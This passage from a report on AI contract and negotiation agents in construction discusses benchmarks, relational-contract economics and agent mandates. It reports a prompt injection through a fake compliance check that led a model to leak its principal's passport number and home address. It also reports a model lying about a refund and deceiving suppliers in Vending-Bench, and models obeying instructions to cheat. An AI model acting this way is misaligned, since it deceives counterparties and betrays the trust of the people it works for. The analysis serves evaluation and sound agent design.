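where *v* is the agreed amount, *r* the worst amount the principal would accept and *v*\* the best a faithful agent could get. If a contractor would take £48,000 and could get £60,000, a settlement of £54,000 scores 0.5. The careful program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing its limit, its score fell to zero, because the counterparty then offered exactly that limit and would not move. Real counterparties may not exploit a leak so ruthlessly, and Liu notes that AI ones often fail to.

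Agents were sometimes slow to adopt new instructions. After the principal tightened the limit, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. In construction, a manager could raise the lowest acceptable settlement from £48,000 to £52,000 after a late invoice arrived, and the agent could still settle at £50,000.

The counterparty's most effective tactic was to include an instruction to the agent in its message, which lowered the average success rate by 12 percentage points compared with a co-operative counterparty. One fake "compliance check" led Gemma-4-12B to disclose its principal's passport number and home address. Stonewalling lowered success by nine points and very low offers by seven, while false deadlines and invented company policies made almost no difference. A contractor should therefore worry more about what the software lets an agent do with outside text than about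 the agent being pressured.

Liu also tried Li and Shi's loyalty rules on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by seven points. Ordinary code that checked the agent's authority before any binding step removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. The code did not read messages, so it could not stop leaks. A contractor could use the same kind of check to enforce a settlement limit, whatever model its agent runs on.

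The largest model in the test had 120 billion parameters, and Liu switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models. They are more relevant to a company that runs a small model on its own computers to keep project records private.

### When keeping a secret breaks the contract

All three tests count some disclosures as failures, which makes sense for someone selling a car. Under a collaborative contract, the counterparty may have a right to the same information, such as an early warning or the time sheets behind a disputed price.

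A contractor might find an uncharted cable and mark the discovery as private. If the project manager then asks whether anything might hold up the trench, an agent trained to protect secrets could give a pleasant answer that does not mention the cable. The agent would score perfectly on a leakage test, but the contractor would have broken its duty to warn.

Huang and colleagues recognise this limit. They exclude cases where the law or an institution requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals on an immigration form, and call for these to be tested separately. They also suggest that software around the model could enforce such duties. For a contract agent, this software could list the matters the contract requires the contractor to disclose, and block any reply about them until a manager had dealt with the warning.

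Li and Shi's instruction to treat the counterparty as a stranger has the same problem. It could protect a contractor from a fake email demanding bank details. But if the agent applied it to every message from a project manager, it would treat a genuine request for help as a tactic, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of mutual trust.

### Misleading suppliers and customers for profit

An agent can keep all its principal's secrets and still cheat other people. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. The second version instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

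In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had told a customer a refund was on its way and then decided not to pay it. The model had also promised suppliers that it would buy only from them, to get lower prices, while it bought from others. Nobody had told it to lie. The lies saved money, and the score didn't measure how the customer or the suppliers felt about them. A contract agent with a target for how much money to recover would have a similar reason to overstate a subcontractor's charges to a client.

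The business was simulated, and the model may have treated it partly as a game. A real supplier could have stopped trading with it or complained to its owner. The results show that the model can behave this way when pursuing profit, but not how often it would do so in a real company.

Developers can change this behaviour, but sometimes with unwanted side effects. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, the previous version's training included exercises in business skills and resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that these exercises had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed them for Opus 4.8, which became more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. A contractor that upgraded to Opus 4.8 could therefore have found its agent accepting worse deals under the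 same instructions.

Li and Shi see this as further evidence that loyalty has an unavoidable downside. But training an agent to keep secrets doesn't have to make it less truthful. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each of their small models, before and after training, for false or misleading statements. They found them in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after. The training that caused problems at Anthropic covered business more broadly, and may have rewarded winning in ways that the secrecy training did not.

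### Vague goals and dishonest results

People may also behave differently when an agent does the work for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested honesty by showing participants the result of a die roll and paying them more for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the number themselves, about 95% were honest.

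Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. Some had to give it explicit rules, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one, and about three-quarters of them stayed honest. Others set a goal for it, anywhere from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and no more than about 16% of them chose full honesty. People who would not tell a lie, or write a rule telling a machine to lie, were often willing to ask for profit and let the machine work out how to get it.

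A manager who tells an agent to recover as much as possible is in much the same position. The agent may inflate a claim without the manager asking for it or even thinking about it. The participants in the experiment played for small sums and knew how the die roll worked, whereas a claims manager may believe that every claim is valid. But the result still gives contractors a reason to state which methods an agent may use, as well as what it should achieve.

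In later experiments, participants gave written instructions to human agents or to language models. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models obeyed far more often than the people did. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated from 2023 and 2024, so their rates of obedience are out of date. General reminders to be ethical had limited effect. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating in the user's instructions worked better. By analogy, a contractor could forbid its agent to claim any hour that does not appear on a time sheet, rather than tell it to act with integrity.

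### Warmth, toughness and price

Few contractors would want an honest or friendly agent if those traits always lost money. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) examines bargaining styles through an international competition. Entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times.

Warmer agents tended to do better on all the main measures, which covered both the value of the deal and how the other side felt about the negotiation. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. An agent can be both warm and dominant, for example by thanking the project manager for a quick reply while holding to a well-supported price.

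The entrants wrote their own instructions, so those who told their agents to be warm may also have been better at designing negotiators in other ways. The agents negotiated single deals and had no later jobs to lose, so a dominant agent that won an extra £5,000 on one claim would get full credit, even if a real client would have held it against the contractor at the next tender.

Anthropic ran two trials, Project Deal and Project Swap, in which AI agents traded on behalf of its employees. According to Liu's summary, the quality of the model affected the prices, but in Project Deal the people it represented did not notice the difference. Similarly, a contractor with a weaker agent than its client's could lose a little on each settlement without noticing. Its staff might be satisfied with the agent, so it would have to compare settlements with an independent estimate to detect the loss.

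### What the tests leave out

The table shows whose losses each test measures.

| Test | Harm to the principal | Wrongs to the counterparty | Duty to co-operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipalBench (*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*) | Leaks, concessions and refusals | Not scored | None |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench (Liu) | Breaches of limits, authority and confidentiality | Defines a check for false claims, but the results do not include it | None |
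| Loyal Agents (Huang and colleagues) | Leaks and manipulated decisions | A separate check for false statements | None; leaves out required disclosures |
| Vending-Bench | Lost profit | Found by reading the logs, but not part of the score | None, though the agent deals with suppliers repeatedly |
| Köbis and colleagues | Not measured | False reports that cost someone else money | None |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Value won or lost | The other side's view of the negotiation | None |

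Vending-Bench comes closest to a building job because the agent runs a business for a simulated year. But the agent and its suppliers have not promised to warn each other of problems. None of these tests shows how an agent would behave over two years with the same project manager, under a contract that requires both sides to co-operate.

A contractor could fill part of this gap by testing an agent on the records of a finished job. It could add events for which it knows the right response, such as a valid claim, a hazard that requires an early warning, and a payment error in the contractor's favour. For each event, the contractor would check what the agent told the manager and what it tried to send to the client. Scoring the two separately would show whether the agent was recovering more money by misleading the client.

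The trial would need many events of each kind. If an agent fails with probability *f*, the chance that it passes *n* independent cases in a row is

(1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

An agent that wrongly stays silent about one hazard in four would pass ten cases in a row about 6% of the time. If the agent passed 100 cases without a failure, the contractor could be 95% confident that the agent's true failure rate was below about 3%, provided the cases resembled future work.

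The contractor cannot tell from old records how the client would have answered a different email. It would have to try the agent on a live job to find out, perhaps starting with early warnings and having a manager read each message before it goes out.

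## When pressing a claim damages the relationship

The client who receives an agent's emails on this job may also choose the contractor for the next one. A valid claim can therefore cost the contractor more than it brings in if the client resents it enough to take later work elsewhere. Companies weighed this risk long before they used software to find claims.

### Claims that companies leave alone

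*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. The companies' managers often settled disputes without mentioning the contract, even when it was detailed and covered the problem.

Cancelled orders were a typical case. If a buyer orders 1,000 widgets at $1 each and then cancels, contract law entitles the seller to its expenses so far plus the profit it would have made. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople said they often had to accept cancellations. "You can't ask a man to eat paper," said one paper salesperson. These sellers routinely gave up valid claims for lost profit to keep their customers.

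A salesperson and a buyer might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and an unhappy buyer could stop ordering or complain to others in the trade. Some managers also thought a company that insisted on a detailed contract would get only what the contract required. Lawsuits often ended the relationship, so companies were more willing to sue when there was little left to save. Perhaps the most common business contract cases to reach the appeal courts came from dealers whose franchises a manufacturer had already cancelled.

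The decision also depended on who made it. Sales departments disliked holding customers to the letter of a contract, while finance departments wanted more formal dealings. A contractor's claims agent might likewise get very different instructions from the finance director than from the manager who meets the client every week.

Some of this tolerance depended on nobody reading the forms in full. Buyers and sellers sent each other forms with conflicting terms on the back, and a clerk with hundreds to check each day read only the front. One packaging manufacturer sampled its orders from 1953 and found that 75% had no agreed terms or no binding contract. An AI agent would read the back of every form and could dispute each conflicting term.

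Macaulay studied manufacturing and left construction for later research. Buyers can usually test a machine part against its specification, but there is more room for honest disagreement about whether a hospital wing meets its own. Construction companies may therefore need their contracts more often than the manufacturers he studied.

### What future co-operation is worth

In economics, a relational contract is an understanding that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. A simple model shows when a contractor is better off holding back a marginal claim, one that is arguable but that the client would resent.

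Suppose the contractor can gain *g* now by pressing the claim, and the client will respond by ending their co-operation for good. Let *v* be what that co-operation is worth to the contractor each year, starting next year, and let δ be the weight the contractor gives to £1 next year compared with £1 today. Pressing the claim then costs the contractor

δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v* ÷ (1 − δ).

It should hold back if

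*g* ≤ δ*v* ÷ (1 − δ).

If *v* is £100,000 and δ is 0.8, next year's co-operation is worth £80,000 today, the following year's £64,000, and so on, for a total of £400,000, so the contractor should give up a £300,000 gain.

The weight δ depends on interest rates and on how likely the relationship is to last. With 5% interest and an 84% chance each year that the two companies will keep working together, δ is 0.84 ÷ 1.05, or 0.8. If that chance drops to 73.5%, perhaps because a rival may buy the client, δ falls to 0.7 and the limit to about £233,000.

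| Gain from pressing | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | Hold back | Hold back |
| £300,000 | Hold back | Press |
| £500,000 | Press | Press |

An AI agent can make many small claims worth more to a contractor than its relationship with the client, because it lowers the cost of pursuing each one. Suppose the agent finds 100 claims worth £5,000 each. If each claim took £2,500 of staff time, the contractor would clear £250,000 by pursuing them all, which is less than the relationship is worth. If the agent does the work for £100 a claim, the contractor clears £490,000, which is more than the relationship is worth, even though the claims are no stronger.

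A client is unlikely to walk away over one £5,000 claim, so an agent that assesses each claim separately has no reason to hold back any of them, and a manager has to keep track of the total.

A resented claim usually makes a break more likely but not certain. If the claim raises the chance of a break by *q*, the limit becomes *q*δ*v* ÷ (1 − δ). If *q* is one quarter and δ is 0.8, the contractor should hold back only if the claim would gain £100,000 or less.

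### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is whether the client thinks the claim is fair. If a crew hits a buried brick structure and the contractor sends an accurate notice the next day, a reasonable client will pay and may trust the contractor more. For such a claim *q* is close to zero, so the contractor gains nothing by holding back, however valuable the relationship. An agent that applied the £400,000 limit to every claim would give up money without helping the relationship.

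The model also assumes that nobody knows when the relationship will end. Gilson and Mnookin (1994) explain in *Disputing Through Agents* that if both sides know which deal will be their last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. This fits the British engineer who looked for every missed claim at the end of a loss-making job. A public client that has to accept the lowest bid gives contractors even less reason for restraint, because it can't reward past goodwill with new work.

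Few real clients would end all co-operation after a single offence. The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised computer tournaments in which the winning strategy was tit for tat, where a player co-operates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Players using it forgive quickly, but Gilson and Mnookin note that it can fail when players misread each other. For example, a client's agent might mistake an honest notice for an attack and reject the next one in return. If the contractor's agent then retaliates, two companies that both want to co-operate could keep punishing each other.

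People don't follow the theory closely even in simple games. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a computer that co-operated until they first failed to, and then never co-operated again. The players knew the computer's strategy, but only 1–3% behaved exactly as the theory predicts. An AI agent might apply the formula far more literally than any manager would, including to claims the formula doesn't fit.

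### Grudging performance

A client that resents a claim may stay in the relationship and become harder to work with. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, distinguish between following the letter of a contract and its spirit. A judge can tell whether a caterer delivered food to a wedding, but not whether the cake was good enough or the caterer was willing to talk through last-minute worries.

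In Hart and Moore's theory, people judge what they get against the best outcome the contract allowed. Someone who gets less feels cheated and withholds help that no court can order. Hart and Moore call this shading. On a building site, a foreman might refuse to swap a delivery slot, or a project manager might take the full two weeks allowed to answer every quotation.

If a party feels short-changed by an amount *a*, it imposes a cost of θ*a* on the other side, where θ is above 0 and no more than 1. Suppose a contract could support any price from £40,000 to £60,000 for removing a slab, the two sides settle on £45,000, and θ is one half. The contractor feels £15,000 short and costs the client £7,500 by being unhelpful. The client feels it paid £5,000 too much and costs the contractor £2,500, so together they lose £10,000.

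They would lose the same £10,000 at any price in that range, because each pound that makes one side less resentful makes the other more resentful. The loss depends on the width of the range. If the contractor's agent persuades the manager that the company deserves £80,000, the range and the loss both double, even if the price stays at £45,000.

Under this theory, a contractor therefore has little reason to drop part of a claim just to avoid a grudge. Accepting £45,000 instead of £60,000 costs it £15,000 and avoids only £7,500 worth of unhelpful behaviour, so it would need another reason, such as the prospect of the next job. Agreeing a daily rate for removing obstructions before anyone finds one would help more, since it leaves less to disagree about. But a contract that fixes everything in advance cannot adapt if the ground is not as expected, and Hart and Moore see the choice of contract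 as a trade-off between flexibility and avoiding disagreement.

In "Contracts as Reference Points" (2008), Oliver Hart and John Moore acknowledged that no single experiment supported exactly what they assumed about shading, which is when people who feel shortchanged hold back on the quality of their work. They relied on related findings, such as people rejecting a greedy offer even when this cost them money. Later laboratory trading games did produce much more shading under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. Those games don't show how large θ, the strength of this reaction, is on a building site, where workers may also take pride in the job.

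### Written guiding principles

Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose a way to narrow such disagreements without fixing every outcome. The parties write general principles into the contract and agree to apply them to events the contract doesn't cover. One principle is loyalty, which here means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, not an agent's loyalty to its principal. Another is equity, which means sharing resources and risks in proportion.

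Frydlinger and Hart's main example is a health authority that pays a group of doctors to look after hospital patients. Fewer family doctors then visit their own patients in hospital, so the group's workload grows. The authority could hire more staff to help. In standard economic theory, the doctors would pay the authority to do this if it benefited them more than it cost the authority. Frydlinger and Hart doubt this would happen, because people dislike paying for something they think they already deserve.

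Suppose θ is again one half, and the extra staff would cost £60,000 and spare the doctors £100,000 worth of strain. If the authority does nothing, the two sides miss out on a joint gain of £40,000. The doctors also feel shortchanged by £100,000 and become unhelpful, which costs the authority £50,000. The total loss is £90,000.

In the model, guiding principles make each side give some weight, λ, to the other's interests when it decides what is reasonable. In a simplified version of the model's formula, a λ of 0.3 means that the authority provides 30% of the extra staff and the doctors feel entitled to 70%. The parties now miss out on £28,000 of the joint gain. The doctors feel short-changed by £40,000, which leads to £20,000 of shading, so the total loss falls to £48,000.

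The model assumes that written principles raise λ, so it can't show that they do. An earlier version, the working paper *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, describes its evidence as case studies and interviews. These can show that the approach can work, but companies that negotiate such principles may already have been unusually willing to co-operate. Frydlinger, a lawyer, also helped to develop the approach.

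NEC4's promise of mutual trust and co-operation resembles a guiding principle, but it comes ready-made in a standard form. Frydlinger and Hart expect guiding principles to work together with formal, well-defined ways for the parties to communicate, so signing the standard clause alone may do less. The principles are also meant to reinforce moral habits that people already have. A contractor that wants its agent to follow the principles has to put them in the agent's instructions.

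### When the weaker company pays for the peace

One objection to this restraint is that "preserving the relationship" often means a small subcontractor gives up money that a large main contractor owes it. The model of repeated dealing supports the objection, because its formula does not distinguish marginal claims from plainly valid ones.

Suppose a subcontractor would earn £100,000 a year from one main contractor if it received everything it was due. The main contractor instead keeps back an amount *w* each year, and will never hire the subcontractor again if it complains. Staying silent preserves a relationship that is still worth *v* − *w* a year, so the subcontractor will claim this year's money only if

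*w* > δ(*v* − *w*) ÷ (1 − δ),

which simplifies to *w* > δ*v*. With a δ of 0.8, the main contractor can keep back up to £80,000 of the £100,000 every year. It has other subcontractors to choose from, so it risks little by doing this.

Macaulay found signs of such power. Car makers drafted careful agreements that left their parts suppliers with minimal legal rights, and a supplier with a lot of money tied up in an order would do a lot to please the buyer. In a comment published with the article, the sociologist William Evan still thought that Macaulay had given too little weight to bargaining power. But power can shift during a job. Even a giant company can depend on a small supplier once production has started, and a main contractor may depend on the only lift installer who can finish on time.

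Restraint makes sense for doubtful claims and for concessions that a company chooses to make, but not for money that the other side clearly owes. A subcontractor's agent could give prompt, polite notice of every clear entitlement and ask the subcontractor's owner before waiving anything. Routine notices may cause less offence than a demand that arrives after months of silence.

This doesn't protect the subcontractor from quietly losing its place on the next tender list. But if its agent kept a record of what each side had given up, the subcontractor would at least know what staying on the list was costing it. If it had waived £60,000 in a year and the main contractor £2,000, the owner could reasonably ask whether the arrangement mainly benefited the main contractor. The principle of equity would also require the main contractor to show restraint, including when its own agent looks for deductions.

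### Why both sides may choose aggressive agents

The other side's choice of agent can also push a company towards aggression. Gilson and Mnookin illustrate this with a lawsuit over $100, and their example applies equally well to a contractor and a client in dispute. Each side can disclose all its evidence or hide the unfavourable part. If both disclose, a judge awards them $50 each. Whenever one side hides evidence, the other has to spend $15 to extract some of it. A side that discloses while the other hides is awarded only $30, so it keeps $15 after this expense.

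| | Client discloses | Client hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Contractor discloses** | $50 each | Contractor $15, client $70 |
| **Contractor hides** | Contractor $70, client $15 | $35 each |

Each side earns more by hiding, whatever the other does. It gets $70 instead of $50 if the other side doesn't hide, and $35 instead of $15 if it does. So both hide and get $35 each, although they could have had $50 each if neither had hidden. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

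An aggressive agent can also win concessions by limiting its principal's choices. This is a form of strategic delegation, which means appointing an agent who will bargain differently than the principal would, in order to change what the other side does. Suppose a contractor would accept as little as £40,000 for a claim and the client would pay up to £60,000 to avoid adjudication. If the contractor's agent cannot accept less than £55,000, and the client knows this, the client's best response is to pay £55,000. But if the client has also appointed an agent that cannot offer more than £45,000, the two agents cannot settle, even though any price between £40,000 and £60,000 would have suited both companies.

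This tactic depends on the other side believing in the limit. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the advantage of such commitments in 1956. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* describes an experiment in which players who could commit in advance did so, though less aggressively than theory predicted. However, *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter and colleagues, 2000) found that laboratory bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents did it than when the principals negotiated face to face.

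Records from New Jersey show what happened when real parties hired experts. Between 1978 and 1995, arbitrators there settled pay disputes for police officers and firefighters by choosing either the employer's final offer or the union's. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied 814 cases and counted how often the employer won:

| | Union without a lawyer | Union with a lawyer |
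|---|---|---|
| **Employer without a lawyer** | 41% | 19% |
| **Employer with a lawyer** | 71% | 45% |

Ashenfelter and Dahl, in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, find that each side did much better by hiring a lawyer when the other had none. When both hired one, the employer won about as often as when neither did, and the difference between 41% and 45% could be chance. The union paid about $5,000 in legal fees per case, and the employer paid up to $15,000. Over time the parties learned the benefit of hiring a lawyer, and eventually nearly all of them hired one.

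The lawyers may have chosen the stronger cases, which would make them look more effective than they were. Ashenfelter and colleagues controlled for the offers in 620 of the cases and still found that a lawyer raised a party's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

AI changes the calculation because an agent costs much less than a lawyer. Suppose an agent costs *x* and gains its principal *a* when only that side has one. If *a* is greater than *x*, both sides will get one, and each will end up *x* worse off than if neither had. That is a serious waste when *x* is $10,000, but when *x* is $10, nearly everyone will buy an agent and the purchase will waste almost nothing. The harm then comes from what the agents do, such as sending a project manager more notices than they can handle or delaying a settlement that both companies want.

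### Agents with a reputation for co-operating

Gilson and Mnookin argue that agents can also solve the problem. Two companies may never sue each other again, but their lawyers expect many more cases. A lawyer who is known for co-operating can charge more and would lose that premium by cheating for one client. A client can therefore make a believable promise to co-operate by hiring such a lawyer.

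For this to work, clients have to reveal their choice of lawyer before the dispute begins. If one client chooses a co-operative lawyer and the other an aggressive one, the first must be able to switch cheaply. After that, neither client can change lawyers. A client then risks nothing by starting with a co-operative lawyer. If the opponent does the same, both get $50 in the example above. If not, the client switches and gets the same $35 as before.

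Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested this on 86 Harvard law students, who played for real money. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. One agent always co-operated, one never did, and a third followed a mixture the student specified. When students simply chose an agent, 17.5% picked the co-operative one. When they knew they could switch if their opponent's agent was not co-operative, 76.1% did. Nine students faced such an agent, and all nine switched.

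The agents in the experiment behaved in fixed, publicly known ways, so it did not test how lawyers earn reputations or whether they act consistently with them. Because the students' agents were more like simple computer programs than lawyers, the result is encouraging for AI, provided each company can find out how the other's agent will behave.

Opposing lawyers may quietly prolong a case because both earn fees from it, and an important client may pressure a co-operative lawyer into becoming aggressive. A vendor that charges for every claim its software handles would have a similar reason to welcome disputes between two of its customers. It would also find it hard to refuse a contractor that provided half its income.

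### Letting the other side see how an agent behaves

A client can learn very little about how a contractor's AI agent will behave from the name of the product. Two contractors could use the same software, with one instructing it to claim only what the time sheets support and the other instructing it to concede nothing. For the client to know what to expect, its contractor would have to show it the instructions or have someone both sides trust inspect them.

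The client needs to know the agent's rules of conduct, but the contractor need not disclose everything. A contractor can reveal that its agent always sends early warnings and never claims unrecorded hours, while keeping private that it would settle for £48,000.

Keeping those rules in place is harder with software than with lawyers. Replacing a lawyer halfway through a case is expensive because the new one has to learn the facts, and Gilson and Mnookin rely on this cost to hold clients to their choice. But a contractor can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute. The contract could require notice of any change and have an independent company run the agent and keep a dated copy of its rules. The client could then change its own agent's rules in response, much as the students could switch.

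An agent could also earn a reputation for honesty from its record. If it made 40 claims worth £1 million in total and clients agreed to £950,000 after checking the evidence, that would be a better sign of honesty than a record of settling for half. A low share might still reflect clients who refuse to pay, so an independent assessor should check a sample of the claims.

Such a record works only if the other side can recognise bad behaviour. Gilson and Mnookin point out that this is easier than proving it in court, since a lawyer can often tell that an opponent has started to play tricks, even without evidence that would satisfy a judge, and can warn colleagues. Project managers could spot an agent's bad behaviour and warn colleagues in the same way, but an early warning that the agent never sent may leave no sign. The record would therefore need to cover warnings as well as claims.

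### Whether cheap checking would reduce disputes

A client's agent can check every claim against the contract, the time sheets and the site photographs. This should discourage exaggeration. Suppose a contractor is tempted to add £10,000 to a claim, and that if the client notices, the contractor loses that sum and spends another £5,000 answering closer scrutiny of its later claims. If *d* is the chance that the client notices, padding the claim pays only when

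10,000(1 − *d*) > 5,000*d*,

or when *d* is below two-thirds. A busy project manager who catches one padded claim in five would not deter the contractor. An agent that catches four in five would.

The number of disputes could still rise. Suppose a contractor sends 100 claims a month and pads 20 of them, and the project manager challenges four of the padded claims and none of the honest ones. The client then installs an agent that catches 80% of padded claims, and the contractor responds by padding only five of its 100 claims. The agent challenges four of those, as many as the project manager did. But if it also wrongly challenges 10% of the 95 honest claims, the total rises to about 14. If it wrongly challenges only 1% of them, the total is about five.

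A client's agent must therefore very rarely mistake an honest claim for a padded one, since honest claims will usually be more common. It could also ask about a doubt informally before anyone rejects the claim. If it asks for a missing time sheet and the contractor's agent sends it within seconds, there may be nothing left to dispute.

The contractor's own agent can prevent some arguments by telling its manager that a claim is weak. Ashenfelter and colleagues found some evidence that lawyers in the early years of the New Jersey system improved outcomes by moderating their clients' biases.

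Checking works best on questions of fact, such as how many hours a crew worked or when a drawing arrived. It helps much less in settling what a phrase means, such as "normal development" in the Edinburgh tram contract. Each company's agent could take a few minutes to produce 50 pages supporting its own interpretation, and an adjudicator would have to consider all 100 pages.

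## Five mandates for an AI contract agent, compared

Two agents that read contracts equally well can behave very differently if their principals give them different mandates, meaning instructions on what to pursue and what they must not do. The five mandates compared here range from recovering as much money as possible for one company to keeping down the cost of a whole project.

In the formulas, *R* is the money the agent recovers from the counterparty and *D* is the list of duties it must fulfil. *P* is the principal's profit on the current job, *F* is the present value of future work from the same counterparty, and *q* is the chance that the agent's conduct ends the relationship. *E* is the entitlement, meaning what the contract gives the claiming party when applied correctly to the facts, and *X* is the figure the agent proposes. *C* is the total cost of the project.

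| Mandate | Objective | Formula | The uncharted cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Recover as much as possible | Maximise *R* | Stays silent |
| Bounded recovery | Recover as much as possible while fulfilling fixed duties to the counterparty | Maximise *R*, subject to *D* | Warns |
| Long-run interest | Make the principal as well off as possible, counting future work | Maximise *P* − *qF* | Warns, unless discovery is very unlikely |
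| Neutral | Apply the contract accurately for both parties | Minimise the gap between *X* and *E* | Warns |
| Alliance | Deliver the project at the lowest total cost | Minimise *C* | Warns |

### Recovering as much as possible

Under the recovery mandate, the principal instructs and pays for the agent, which may keep secret anything the law allows it to. The agent has no reason to mention the cable, because the principal always recovers at least as much if the agent stays silent as if it gives a warning.

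A principal can abuse this mandate without asking for anything improper. A manager could ask only for the best result and, if the agent lied to get it, say that nobody had ordered the lie. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested and trained AI bargaining agents and found strategic deception among them. It warns that the same risk can arise wherever companies train and use agents to maximise financial gain.

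That excuse has become riskier for large companies in Britain. Since September 2025, they can be prosecuted for failing to prevent fraud by people associated with them, even if senior managers did not know about it (Beale & Co, *Key Legal and Industry Changes in 2026*, 2026). If an agent drafted a false claim and an employee sent it knowing it was false, the company's instruction to the agent to recover as much as possible would not help show that the company had tried to prevent fraud.

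Mistakes can also spread quickly. Liang and Xu point out that AI multiplies systematic errors as well as gains, because it lets companies bargain with suppliers they could not afford to negotiate with one by one. If a main contractor's agent misread one clause, it could notify 300 subcontractors of the same baseless deduction in a morning.

The recovery mandate suits few collaborative contracts. It could work for a last claim against a company the principal will never deal with again, if a person checks the facts. It could also work as an internal search, where the agent lists possible claims for a manager but cannot contact anyone.

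### Recovering money within fixed duties

The bounded mandate adds a list of duties that the agent may not break for financial gain. For an NEC4 job, the list might require the agent to give early warnings, make no false statements, claim only hours that appear on the time sheets, and hand over cost records when a price is in dispute. The principal still instructs and pays the agent.

The bounded mandate lets the agent keep its principal's bargaining position private. Huang and colleagues define loyalty as control over what an agent discloses. In their example, a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price. A candid answer would help the seller and weaken the buyer, so the buyer's agent can decline to give one. But the agent can't withhold a fact that the contract requires its principal to disclose.

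The list makes the agent warn about the cable, but the recovery target still affects every decision the list doesn't cover. Suppose the crew could reroute the trench for either £20,000 or £30,000. With a 10% fee, the contractor recovers £22,000 for the cheaper route and £33,000 for the other, so the agent has a reason to recommend the more expensive one. It can also send doubtful notices in bulk unless the list forbids this. A company could abuse the mandate by writing a very short list and advertising that its agent follows strict rules.

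This mandate suits NEC4 because the contract already spells out many of the duties. It also suits the 2024 edition of the JCT contracts, another widely used British family. Article 3 now requires the parties to work together in good faith and "in a spirit of trust and respect", a provision that was only a supplementary clause in the 2016 edition (Dobson, 2026). Article 3 also requires each party to address uncollaborative behaviour, so an agent might have to raise the other side's bad conduct as well as avoid its own.

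One objection is that the duties weaken a contractor whose client uses the recovery mandate. Suppose the evidence supports a claim for £50,000, but the client's agent takes 20% off every claim it receives. An honest contractor would get £40,000, while one that claimed £62,500 would get £50,000. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which compared people, language models and statistical programs in a bargaining game, warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation.

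However, the duties do not require the agent to concede anything. It can reject the £40,000, point to the time sheets and recommend adjudication, where the client would have to justify taking a fifth off every claim. A contractor that had padded its claim would have no evidence for the extra £12,500. But adjudication can cost more than the £10,000 at stake, which makes it a weaker threat in a dispute this small, so the honest contractor will probably lose some money.

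The contractor can limit that loss by separating duties from courtesies. Its agent should keep giving early warnings however the client behaves, because the contract requires them. But where the law allows, the agent could stop reminding the client about forgotten deadlines if the client never returns the courtesy.

### Counting future work

An agent with the long-run mandate subtracts the expected loss of future work from today's profit. Suppose *F* is £400,000 and there is a one-in-four chance that the client will end the relationship if it discovers that the contractor kept silent about the cable. Discovery then costs the contractor another £100,000 on average. Silence is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 14,000 ÷ 254,000, or about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 11 when the contractor ignores future work. A company that wants this agent to warn the client every time therefore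 has to make the warning a fixed duty.

A director who oversees several jobs should set the value of *F*, because a site manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to set it too low, and a sales manager might set it too high to please a customer. The agent should keep *F* private, because a client could use the figure to work out how much it could safely refuse to pay. Even without knowing *F*, a client could exploit the mandate by hinting at future work it does not intend to award.

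The main objection is that software has to guess what the relationship is worth, and a small change in its assumptions can change the answer a lot. The £400,000 figure is based on a weight of 0.8 on next year's money, as in the earlier model of repeated dealing. With a weight of 0.9, *F* would be £900,000. An agent that raised the weight to 0.9 after reading a few friendly emails would become willing to give up more than twice as much money.

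Managers guess too, usually without writing down a number that a colleague could question. The agent can also make the choice easier to judge by working out the break-even risk. If a claim is worth £30,000 and *F* is £400,000, dropping the claim makes sense only if pressing it has more than a 7.5% chance of ending the relationship. The manager may know that the client's director is about to retire, or that a rival has already won the next job, and can use that to judge whether the risk is above 7.5%.

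This mandate suits private clients with regular work and long-term agreements that cover many jobs. It is harder to apply to public work. Beale & Co notes that under the Procurement Act 2023, breach of contract and poor performance can be grounds for excluding a supplier from British public contracts, so a contractor that behaves badly on one job could lose work with other public clients too.

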